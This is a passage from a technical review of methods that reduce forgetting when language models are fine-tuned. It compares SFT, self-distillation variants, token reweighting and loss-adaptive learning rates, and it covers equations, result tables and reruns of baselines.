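$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_t \text{KL}\big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \big) \right]$$

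This is reverse KL, which the theory behind the method calls for. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with forward KL, which changes what the method can teach. In the earlier distillation example, the student's probabilities for A, B and C were 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the teacher's were 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. Forward KL pushes C's logit up by 0.79, compared with 0.99 for SFT and 0.06 for reverse KL. The practical version therefore keeps SFT's large updates on unlikely tokens, but only where the demonstration changes the model's prediction and only in text the student wrote.

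The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's:

$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi$$

Shenfeld and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.02, the teacher would need about 34 steps to close half the distance to a student that had stopped changing. A frozen teacher kept training stable, but the student learned less. Using the student's current weights as the teacher made training unstable, because small random changes fed back into the targets.

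### The implicit reward and the in-context assumption

The method also has a reading as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The argument starts from the implicit reward behind DPO, which is, up to constants, the log ratio of the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*_{k+1}$, to the current model, $\pi_k$. Nobody knows $\pi^*_{k+1}$. The in-context assumption is that the model behaves like it when the demonstration is in the prompt:

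$$\pi^*_{k+1}(y \mid x) \approx \pi(y \mid x, c)$$

Substituting this and dropping the constants leaves a reward that anyone can compute:

$$r(x,y,c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

Per token, this is the same advantage as in ordinary on-policy distillation, so the derivation fits the theoretical loss but not the forward KL used in the experiments. The derivation also holds for any text $c$, even a useless one, so whether the reward is good depends entirely on the assumption.

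The assumption is that the teacher's own answers earn close to the highest possible reward, and that the teacher is about as near to the current model as a policy that good can be. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both parts on ToolAlpaca, where a model has to write the correct call to a software tool, given the tool's description and a user's request. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples alone and 100% with the demonstrations in its prompt. They also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found them all valid. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT.

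I would not read too much into the 100%, one might say, since the demonstration contains the right call.

 

A harder test would examine how the teacher grades the student's wrong answers, because training uses the teacher to grade. The SFT model is also an easy comparison for nearness. Testing the second part of the assumption requires comparing the teacher with the nearest policy that solves the task.

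### Three skills

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use or clinical questions. They measured retention as the average of six tests, which cover general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and code. Each pair gives accuracy on the new task, then that average:

| Method | Science | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
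| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then distillation from the original model | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation learned the most and forgot the least on all three tasks. The repair method from Thinking Machines (third row) recovered between 45% and 81% of what SFT had lost. DFT forgot at most half as much as SFT on every task. It also learned slightly more than SFT on tool use and medicine, a better result than it had in the comparisons by Diao and colleagues and by Wang, Sun and colleagues.

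After science training, self-distillation lowered the instruction-following score from 74.3 to 66.8, a real loss that doesn't show in the averages. SFT lowered it to 35.3, and that drop accounts for more than half of SFT's total forgetting after science training.

Each method was run with a range of learning rates, batch sizes and epochs, and the reported model is the one with the best validation accuracy on the new task. This selection does not favour SFT runs that forget less. The next section covers a rerun with retuned SFT.

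When one model learned the three skills in sequence with self-distillation, it kept the earlier skills while learning each new one. With SFT, performance on a skill dropped as soon as training moved to the next. The gains in the single-skill runs persisted when the models had up to 128 attempts per question, so they don't come only from sharpening.

Self-distillation also helps when the demonstrations contain answers but no reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, scored 31.2% on the medical task before training. SFT on bare answers lowered this to 23.5% and cut the average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%, with an average response of 4,180 tokens. The teacher is shown the short answer but still generates and scores text like a reasoning model, so training doesn't push the student to abandon long reasoning.

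### New facts

For the knowledge test, Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. Under strict accuracy, an answer is correct only if every detail is right. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, require the new facts without naming them.

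| Method | Strict accuracy | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

The comparison with SFT isn't quite even, because the teacher's prompt contained the article as well as the answer, while SFT trained only on the questions and answers. With only the article in the teacher's prompt, self-distillation reached 75% strict accuracy. With only the answer, which matched the information SFT had, it scored lower still and did worse than SFT. Being able to use the article is an advantage of the method, but it is separate from any advantage of training on the student's own text.

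*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a much worse result on LiveNews, a set of questions about recent news. Its self-distillation teacher had only the answer in its prompt. The paper also proposes Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), which uses the same kind of teacher and forward KL but applies them along the demonstration's text, so the student writes nothing. The pairs give accuracy on the news questions, then the average of five general tests:

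| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 / 64.4 | 1.0 / 62.0 | 0.3 / 66.0 |
| SFT | 36.8 / 57.4 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 48.3 / 60.5 |
| Self-distillation | 10.3 / 59.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 5.8 / 65.1 |
| GCD | 38.0 / 57.9 | 38.8 / 54.4 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

Self-distillation retained the most here largely because it learned little. According to the paper, it learned little because a student with no knowledge of the news writes mostly wrong answers, and the teacher's predictions after wrong text are a poor guide. The paper used the same learning rate for every method on a given model, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues tuned theirs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

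### The same teacher on fixed text

The teacher, which is the model with the demonstration in its prompt, can also write the training data. Shenfeld and colleagues tested two versions of this on tool use. The student either trained with SFT on the teacher's answers, much as in rewriting self-distillation, or learned to match the teacher's full probabilities on those answers. Both versions beat ordinary SFT on the new task, but neither was as accurate as self-distillation on the student's own text.

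GCD had the highest tool-use accuracy of the three trained methods on all four models tested, and on-policy self-distillation beat SFT on only one of them. But GCD's average on the general tests, which measure retention, was less than a point above SFT's on every model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT scored 62.9% on tool use and 57.0 on the general tests, GCD 71.1% and 57.7, and self-distillation 60.8% and 60.4. Self-distillation learned nearly as much as SFT on that model and retained 3.4 points more, which is the clearest sign in these results that training on the student's own text helps retention. On Qwen3-8B-Base, however, self-distillation retained less than SFT.

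### Cost and failures

Shenfeld and colleagues report that self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and 4 times the training time. But it needs only one answer per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group.

The method depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On the science task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT. The 7-billion model did 4 points better and the 14-billion model 7 points better.

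Students also pick up phrases that make sense only with the demonstration in view, such as "Based on the text" at the start of an answer. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixes this. A harder limit is that the teacher can only show behaviour that a prompt can bring out of the model. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step.

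### Other things to put in the teacher's prompt

Two other groups arrived at nearly the same algorithm in January 2026. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) proposed On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) for improving reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) proposed Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) for tasks where a program can check the answer.

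| Method | What the teacher's prompt adds | Teacher's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-conditioned self-distillation | an expert's demonstration | moving average of the student |
| OPSD | a reference solution | frozen at the start |
| SDPO | error messages, or a correct answer the model wrote itself | moving average, or held near the start |

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) points out that the teacher's advantage in OPSD comes from reading the solution, not from having more parameters. SDPO needs no outside solution. If one of the student's attempts at a problem succeeds, SDPO puts it in the teacher's prompt for grading the failed ones. If none succeeds, the teacher can still use feedback from the program, such as a division-by-zero error on line 73.

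Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and measured retention on four other tests. As a baseline, they ran SFT on correct answers that the initial teacher had written:

| Method | LiveCodeBench | Instruction following | Hard chat prompts | Creative writing | General knowledge | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
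| SFT on the teacher's answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

SDPO learned the most and lost 1.1 points on average, compared with 1.7 for GRPO and 2.1 for SFT. These small differences suggest that SFT does little damage when its text comes from the same model. The programming scores come from the training problems, though with some tests held back, so they are weak evidence of performance on new problems.

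SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. Accuracy depended on the teacher's weights here too. The best accuracy was 36.1% when the teacher used the student's current weights, 48.8% when it was frozen and 49.3% when it used a moving average.

### Harm to reasoning

Kim, Luo and colleagues later found that self-distillation can make a model worse at mathematics (*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, 2026). They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with SDPO on about 14,000 maths problems, and its accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. Training with GRPO instead raised both scores slightly.

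They trace the damage to lost expressions of doubt. A reasoning model working alone often writes "wait", "hmm" or "maybe" before it tries another route. With a full solution in its prompt, it has little need to. On 100 difficult problems, the model used 13,054 tokens and 182 such words per answer working alone, but only 1,873 tokens and 9 such words with a solution to follow. A teacher that sees the solution therefore gives low scores to expressions of doubt that the student needs.

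Two experiments support this account. In the first, SFT on 800 correct answers written without help lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 54.8% to 51.0%, while SFT on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. In the second, penalising ten words that express doubt during GRPO also lowered performance, though by less than SDPO did. Both interventions also shortened the answers, so some of the harm may come from less working rather than from the missing words themselves.

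Kim and colleagues attribute SDPO's success on chemistry to the limited variety of the problems. The chemistry set has only six main types, so a model can learn a short, confident routine for each. When they trained on up to 128 maths problems, SDPO also raised the training score quickly. With 512, it fell behind GRPO, and on unfamiliar problems it ended below the untrained model at every training set size. They also found that a frozen teacher did less harm than a moving average, the reverse of what Shenfeld's and Hübotter's groups found on their tasks. A moving-average teacher follows the student, so it becomes more confident as the student does.

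One remedy is to show the teacher less of the solution. Removing the thinking and leaving only the final write-up reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) goes further and gives the teacher hints at three levels of abstraction, none with explicit solution steps.

Shorter reasoning can't explain every failure, because OPSD sometimes makes answers longer. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with OPSD and tested them on four sets of competition problems. Average accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7%, and answers grew by 18%. More training steps generally made results worse, and the small gains came mostly with short rollouts.

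Accuracy did rise, to 56.2%, in one setup where the student wrote its training answers with Qwen3's thinking mode off, the teacher graded them with it on, and the test used thinking mode. But the models still scored 55.4% when Li and colleagues removed the solution from the teacher's prompt, so most of the gain came from the difference in mode.

OPSD's loss may also weaken the solution's influence. To stop a few tokens from dominating, it caps each token's contribution to the forward KL, and Li and colleagues set the cap at 0.05. In the example, C contributes $0.8 \log(0.8/0.01) = 3.5$, far above the cap, so its term has no gradient. If the software differentiates the loss as written, the remaining terms push A by −0.08, B by +0.08 and C by −0.002. C would be pushed up only after the student already gave it a probability above 0.75.

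### Following the teacher part of the way

Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, argue that the student shouldn't copy the teacher's full distribution at every token. Their target lies between the student's distribution $P$ and the teacher's $T$:

$$Q(v) \propto P(v)^{1-\lambda}\, T(v)^{\lambda}$$

They don't set $\lambda$ directly. They require the target to carry a fraction $\rho$ of the teacher's information at that position, and solve for the $\lambda$ that gives

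$$\sum_v Q(v) \log \frac{T(v)}{P(v)} = \rho\, \text{KL}(T \,\|\, P)$$

$Q$ is the closest distribution to the student that meets this requirement. In the example, $\rho = 0.25$ gives $\lambda \approx 0.68$ and target probabilities of about 0.41, 0.20 and 0.39 for A, B and C. C's logit then rises by 0.38 instead of 0.79. A second term, with a weight of 0.002, keeps the student close to the frozen base model.

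Across four models and two tasks, iSDFT beat ordinary self-distillation in seven of eight cases and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.7 points. Of 48 retention scores, 73% were no more than half a point below the base model's, compared with 52% for the best baseline. In an ablation on Qwen3-1.7B, iSDFT's partial target improved learning, while its anchor improved 26 of 32 retention scores but did not help with the new task.

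However, the target is partway to the teacher only for the first 150 steps, while Khamis and colleagues raise $\rho$ from 0.25 to 1. After that, the target is the full teacher. Their results are better evidence for a gradual start than for keeping the target partway throughout training. In a test of sequential learning, iSDFT lost 2.0 points on the first skill and ordinary self-distillation lost 2.1.

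On-policy methods did badly in one case, training OLMo3-7B-Think on science, where iSDFT reached 17.1% and self-distillation 13.6%, compared with 58.1% for DFT. Training cut off the student's answers at 1,024 tokens, which may be too few for a model that reasons at length. This limit doesn't affect DFT in the same way, because DFT learns from the demonstration's text. But DFT also scored zero on tool use with another model, and all the methods shared one learning rate, so the baselines could probably do better with separate tuning.

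### A theory of sparse updates

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why self-distillation forgets less than SFT. It models reasoning as a walk through a graph. Each node is a state of the argument, such as an equation, and nodes that differ only by routine manipulation form a cluster. Steps within a cluster are easy, and steps between clusters are the key ideas. A task is solved when the walk ends in the right cluster.

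SFT trains on every step of a correct path. In self-distillation, the teacher gets a hint that lists only the path's key steps, so its predictions differ from the student's only at the nodes where those steps begin. Everywhere else the two agree, so the gradient is zero. On a path with forty routine steps and three key ones, self-distillation would update the student at three nodes, while SFT would update it at all forty-three.

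They prove that self-distillation on later tasks leaves the guarantee for an earlier task intact. Under SFT, if the old task's correct paths were all equally likely and a fraction $\theta$ of them conflict with the new task, the old success rate eventually falls to at most $1-\theta$ times its earlier value. With six conflicting paths out of ten, a model that always solved the old task would end up solving it at most 40% of the time. SFT's one advantage in the theory is that it can correct routine errors left over from pretraining, which self-distillation preserves.

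Four assumptions carry the result:

- **Conflicts occur only in routine steps.** Related tasks never need different key steps from the same node.
- **Pretraining has already taught the routine steps.** The model nearly always finds a node from which a correct key step is possible, and gives every key step a small but nonzero probability.
- **Each node has its own weights.** An update at one node cannot change the model's behaviour at another.
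- **The hint contains only key steps.**

The theory's conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. Self-distillation changes only key steps, and the theory rules out conflicts between key steps, so little forgetting can occur. Real networks violate the third assumption because all their predictions share the same weights, and real demonstrations violate the fourth because they also contain routine steps.

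In a simulation that satisfied the assumptions, self-distillation retained all four tasks while SFT forgot the first three. Uemura and Suzuki also trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then probability, using a graph built from the model's own solutions. Self-distillation kept the algebra performance that SFT lost, and it changed predictions little at nodes without a hint. But they also let a hint move the teacher by at most 0.1 nats, a limit SFT did not have.

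The proof of retention does not require the student to write the text. In this model, SFT restricted to the key steps would update the same few nodes and be just as safe. The theory therefore explains the benefit of leaving most tokens alone better than it explains any benefit of on-policy data. Masking and token weights are also meant to leave most tokens alone.

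## Whether on-policy data or gentler training prevents the forgetting

Reinforcement learning and self-distillation train on the model's own text, and in most comparisons so far, both caused less forgetting than SFT. But those SFT runs may have caused more forgetting than necessary, because researchers usually pick the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task. They would then pick a large rate that scores slightly better there even if it does much more damage elsewhere. Under this rival explanation, the forgetting comes mostly from large training steps, and it matters little whether the model wrote the text.

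If on-policy data prevents forgetting, a model trained on its own text should forget less than one trained on text from another source at the same learning rate. If forgetting depends on step size instead, SFT with small steps should cause little forgetting while teaching the model about as much as before.

### Varying the writer, the loss and the step size separately

Piskorz and colleagues tested the first prediction with distillation, because it let them change which model generated the text while keeping everything else fixed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, science questions or Countdown puzzles, froze it, and used it to teach Llama-3.2-1B. The text came from the student or the teacher, the loss was forward or reverse KL, and the learning rate was $10^{-5}$ or $5 \times 10^{-5}$. They trained every combination for 150 steps with three random seeds.

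At the lower rate, the average of seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. These ranges cover both writers and both losses, so even a student trained on its own text dropped more than 11 points at the higher rate.

Models could avoid this damage and still learn the new tasks just as well. With forward KL, accuracy on the new tasks was between 71% and 73% at both learning rates, regardless of which model generated the training text. Reverse KL was much less reliable, with accuracies from 35% to 72%. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, forgetting rose steadily with the learning rate for both models' text, and the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting at nearly every rate.

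They also blended the two writers, drawing each token with probability

$$\pi_\lambda(v) \propto \pi_S(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\; \pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

Setting $\lambda = -1$ gives the teacher's text and $\lambda = 1$ gives the student's, while values outside this range exaggerate what distinguishes one model from the other. Forgetting changed little as $\lambda$ varied. In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using one seed, text more typical of the student caused more forgetting under forward KL at the higher learning rate, the opposite of what the on-policy explanation predicts.

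Another observation does not fit well with the idea that a model's own text protects it from forgetting by resembling what it already writes. Early in on-policy training with forward KL at the lower learning rate, the Llama student wrote nearly random text for a time. Yet by step 50 it had lost only 1.3 points on the unrelated tests in the science runs and 0.8 in the medical runs.

The main pattern held under several changes to the set-up, including longer maths solutions, which averaged 622 tokens instead of about 100. Removing the usual cap on gradient size made reverse KL less accurate, but the learning rate still largely determined forgetting. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that this is because Adam, the standard training algorithm, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. The length of a step then depends mainly on the learning rate and much less on the size of the gradient.

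Under Adam, halving the loss on every token would leave the steps almost unchanged. DFT's token weights therefore have more effect on which tokens dominate a step than on the step's size. This may be one reason DFT can move a model further than SFT does.

The experiment refutes the claim that on-policy text is enough to prevent forgetting. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because every student learned from a teacher's probabilities rather than a reward. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The off-policy text was also fairly close to the students' own output, since it came from a larger model in the same family, whereas SFT demonstrations often come from people or unrelated models.

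### What the student's own text improved

On-policy text did help with harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues trained the Countdown students on puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. Students trained on their own text scored 10 to 15% higher, with either KL direction. In the experiment with longer maths solutions, on-policy text with reverse KL also scored best, but each condition had only one run.

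The advantage on harder puzzles didn't reliably last through further training. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best models included students trained on the teacher's text with forward KL, even though those students had started near 0%. Some students trained with reverse KL improved quickly and then collapsed.

On-policy text can also keep a student from picking up a teacher's habits. In one experiment, the teacher had instructions to reason in Spanish, and students learned to answer in Spanish in every condition except on-policy text with reverse KL. This is probably because the student starts out writing in English, and the teacher still assigns a fair probability to English continuations of English text. Reverse KL lets the student keep producing those continuations, while forward KL penalises it for giving the Spanish ones too little probability. When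 the teacher writes the training text, that text is already in Spanish.

This matters for retention when the damage is that a model copies a format, as with the models that answered ordinary questions in the style of their training data. A lower learning rate may also limit such copying, but here the difference came from who wrote the data and which loss was used.

### Rerunning the SFT baselines

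Joshi, Srebro and Malach tested the second prediction in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They reran the SFT baselines from two of the papers that credit on-policy data with preventing forgetting, mainly changing the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples averaged into each step).

For the self-distillation paper, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same tool-use data and averaged six tests of earlier abilities:

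| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| SFT | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| SFT | $10^{-5}$ | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| Self-distillation | $10^{-5}$ | 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 |

The gentler SFT run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. Anyone choosing by the tool-use score alone would have picked the run with more forgetting.

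The same change worked when the model learned science first and tool use second. With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ in both stages, the model lost much of its science skill during SFT on tool use, as the original paper had reported. With the learning rate lowered to $10^{-5}$ and the batch size halved in the second stage, the model kept both skills about as well with SFT as with self-distillation.

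They then reran four of the comparisons in which Chen and colleagues had found severe forgetting. Each pair gives the gain on the new task, then the average drop on five others:

| Model and task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
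| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

Gentler settings removed between 81% and all of the forgetting. The model also learned more on MMLU with them, so the original settings were bad for that task. SFT matched GRPO in one case, the 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU. GRPO kept an advantage in the other cases, and the 1-billion-parameter model forgot almost nothing with GRPO but still lost 3 or 4 points with SFT.

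The appendix by Chen and colleagues gives a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but their released SFT script uses $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and Joshi and colleagues followed the script. The published SFT runs probably used the script's rate too, because the reruns at that rate lost 33.0 and 25.9 points, close to the published 38.5 and 27.8, whereas SFT on IFEval at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ lost only 1.6. The GRPO reruns used $5 \times 10^{-6}$. If the original GRPO runs did too, the published comparison on this model also compared GRPO with SFT at ten times the learning rate.

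The gentler runs took smaller steps that added up to a similar total, so they did not simply train less. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 gives eight times as many steps per pass through the data. Summed over all steps, the learning rate in the gentler run was 1.6 times the original's on MMLU and 0.8 times on tool use. Some of the movement may cancel out, because small batches give noisier gradients.

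Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown, where the original gap between SFT and GRPO was widest, because the released SFT demonstrations contain no reasoning. If the original runs used those demonstrations, SFT trained the models to answer arithmetic puzzles without reasoning, while GRPO allowed them to reason. That could explain both SFT's smaller gains and the odd collapse of the SFT models' chat replies after Countdown training.

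### Tuning both methods for gain and retention

It is easier to find a good SFT setting after the fact than in advance. Joshi and colleagues therefore used a selection rule to compare SFT with self-distillation. They added the gain on the new task to the change in average score on nine tests of earlier abilities, and picked the setting with the highest total. On the science and bar exam tasks, they chose settings on one set of questions and reported results on another, but tool use had too few questions to split.

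They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model. Self-distillation got 42, because it also has a setting for how quickly the teacher follows the student. These are the gains and drops at the chosen settings:

| New task | SFT, 7B | Self-distillation, 7B | SFT, 14B | Self-distillation, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 | 26.5 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 3.1 |
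| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 | 7.6 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 2.0 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 | 19.9 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 3.0 |

Self-distillation and SFT perform similarly on science and tool use, though on science the model learns a little more and forgets a little more with self-distillation. On the bar exam, models of both sizes learn more and forget less with self-distillation. When forgetting was limited to 3 points, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 18.5 points on the bar exam with self-distillation and 7.3 with SFT. Some of this gain is recall, because many of the test questions are rewordings of training questions, but the comparison of retention is still fair. The model lost 19 points on maths problems with SFT and 2 with self-distillation.

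The bar exam result is the best evidence in these reruns that self-distillation offers something tuning can't. But it doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy text, because the teacher also provides softer targets, which are closer to the student's own predictions than the demonstrations are.

Self-distillation was also easier to tune. The range of learning rates between mild forgetting (a drop of 2 points) and catastrophic forgetting (12 points) was wider than for SFT on all three tasks, and the damage beyond that range was less severe. But it still needed tuning. Tuning self-distillation for bar exam score alone raised that score by 0.1 points and lowered performance on earlier abilities by another 3.1. Tuning SFT for science score alone gained 2.2 points on science and lost 7.1 on earlier abilities.

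Joshi and colleagues estimate that self-distillation took 1.9 times as much compute to train as SFT, less than the original paper reported. A trainer could use the extra compute to try more SFT settings instead, and a fairly small search may be enough. They started with the smallest batch size and ran a binary search over learning rates, which took four SFT runs per task instead of 21. This found the best setting for science and tool use, and a setting 2.7 points below the best for the bar exam. Using only three of the nine tests (MMLU, maths problems and harmful requests) led to the same choices as using all nine.

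Both shortcuts require tests of the abilities one wants to keep. Joshi and colleagues couldn't tell harmful runs from harmless ones by the training loss or the size of the change in weights. They didn't report the KL divergence from the starting model, which was the best predictor of forgetting in *RL's Razor*. Small steps could work by keeping that divergence low, in which case gentler training and on-policy data would be two ways of staying close to the starting model.

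*RL's Razor* is also harder to dismiss than the papers Joshi and colleagues reran, because Shenfeld and colleagues compared the methods at every level of new-task accuracy instead of choosing a single top-scoring model. But a sweep can still miss the good settings if its lowest learning rate is too high or its batches are too large. None of the papers discussed here has settled this by repeating those language-model experiments with a wider sweep, and Joshi and colleagues say their own work doesn't explain why SFT forgets.

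### Small steps and unlikely tokens

Before these reruns, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already made the case for low learning rates in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They trained models on medical calculations (MedCalc) and on judging whether a product matches a shopper's search (ESCI). Models trained at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ usually learned the task about as well as those trained at larger rates, with much less damage to instruction following, maths and code. They note that many papers reporting severe forgetting had used $5 \times 10^{-6}$ or $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

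Their theory treats a training step as moving the model's probabilities a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the data. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, the extra loss on old text is at most

$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term and leave the first alone, so even tiny steps don't guarantee zero forgetting. This agrees with the experiments, in which low rates didn't always eliminate the damage and sometimes left a gap on the new task.

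The theory also implies that the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the expected number of unlikely tokens per example, so four times as many unlikely tokens require steps half as large. In the shopping task, models trained on bare labels tolerated a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, while models also trained on written reasoning did better at $10^{-6}$.

This offers a way to reconcile the two explanations. Text or targets to which the model already assigns high probability may widen the range of safe learning rates, without being necessary at a low rate. Self-distillation's tolerance of higher rates fits this, because its teacher is nearly the same model as the student. In the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, a separately trained teacher scored the student's text and at the start gave its tokens an average probability of about 20%, so the targets were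 still unlikely under the student model even though the student had generated the text.

Lin and colleagues also propose a token weight, Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR). In the version described in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a token with probability $p$ gets the weight

$$w = \max\left(p^{1/\tau},\; 0.01\right)$$

At every step, the software resets $\tau$ to the median of the average losses of the examples in the batch. At $\tau = 1$, the method is DFT with a minimum weight. At $\tau = 0.5$, it reduces the weights further, so a token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25. Token C from the three-token example, with probability 0.01, would get 0.0001, which the minimum raises to 0.01.

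TALR's benefit over plain SFT with a low learning rate is modest. On MedCalc, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, plain SFT averaged 53.4% on the task and 69.2% on general tests across three models, while TALR averaged 50.1% on the task and 71.7% on general tests. On Qwen3-4B, TALR scored 6 points lower than plain SFT on the task and only 0.4 points higher on the general tests.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

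A fixed low rate has trouble with new facts, as do token weights. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose a schedule called FINCH that leaves the SFT loss alone and takes smaller steps while that loss is high. It rests on a bound for how much one training step can raise the loss on old text:

$$C_1\, \eta \sqrt{L} + C_2\, \eta^2 L$$

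Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the loss on the current batch, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The argument has three parts:

1. If the network is smooth enough, one step can change the log-probability of any old answer by at most about a constant times the learning rate times the length of the gradient.
2. The gradient is the gap between the model's probabilities and the target's, passed back through the network. Its length is therefore at most a constant times the size of that gap.
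3. By Pinsker's inequality, which limits the gap between two distributions by the square root of their KL divergence, the gap is at most a constant times $\sqrt{L}$.

To keep the main term of the bound constant, FINCH sets

$$\eta = \min\left( \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L} + \varepsilon}},\; 5 \times 10^{-5} \right)$$

where $\bar{L}$ is a moving average of the batch loss and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. With $\eta_{\text{base}} = 10^{-5}$, the learning rate would be $5 \times 10^{-6}$ at a loss of 4 and $10^{-5}$ at a loss of 1, and it would reach the cap at 0.04.

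Prashant and colleagues tested this on 200 invented authors, whose biographies no model could have known. Each pair gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the authors, then the average change on four general tests:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 / 0 | 52.8 / 0 |
| SFT | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| SFT, small fixed rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
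| DFT | 55.8 / −1.1 | 58.8 / −4.2 |
| TALR | 62.5 / −2.5 | 63.3 / −4.8 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

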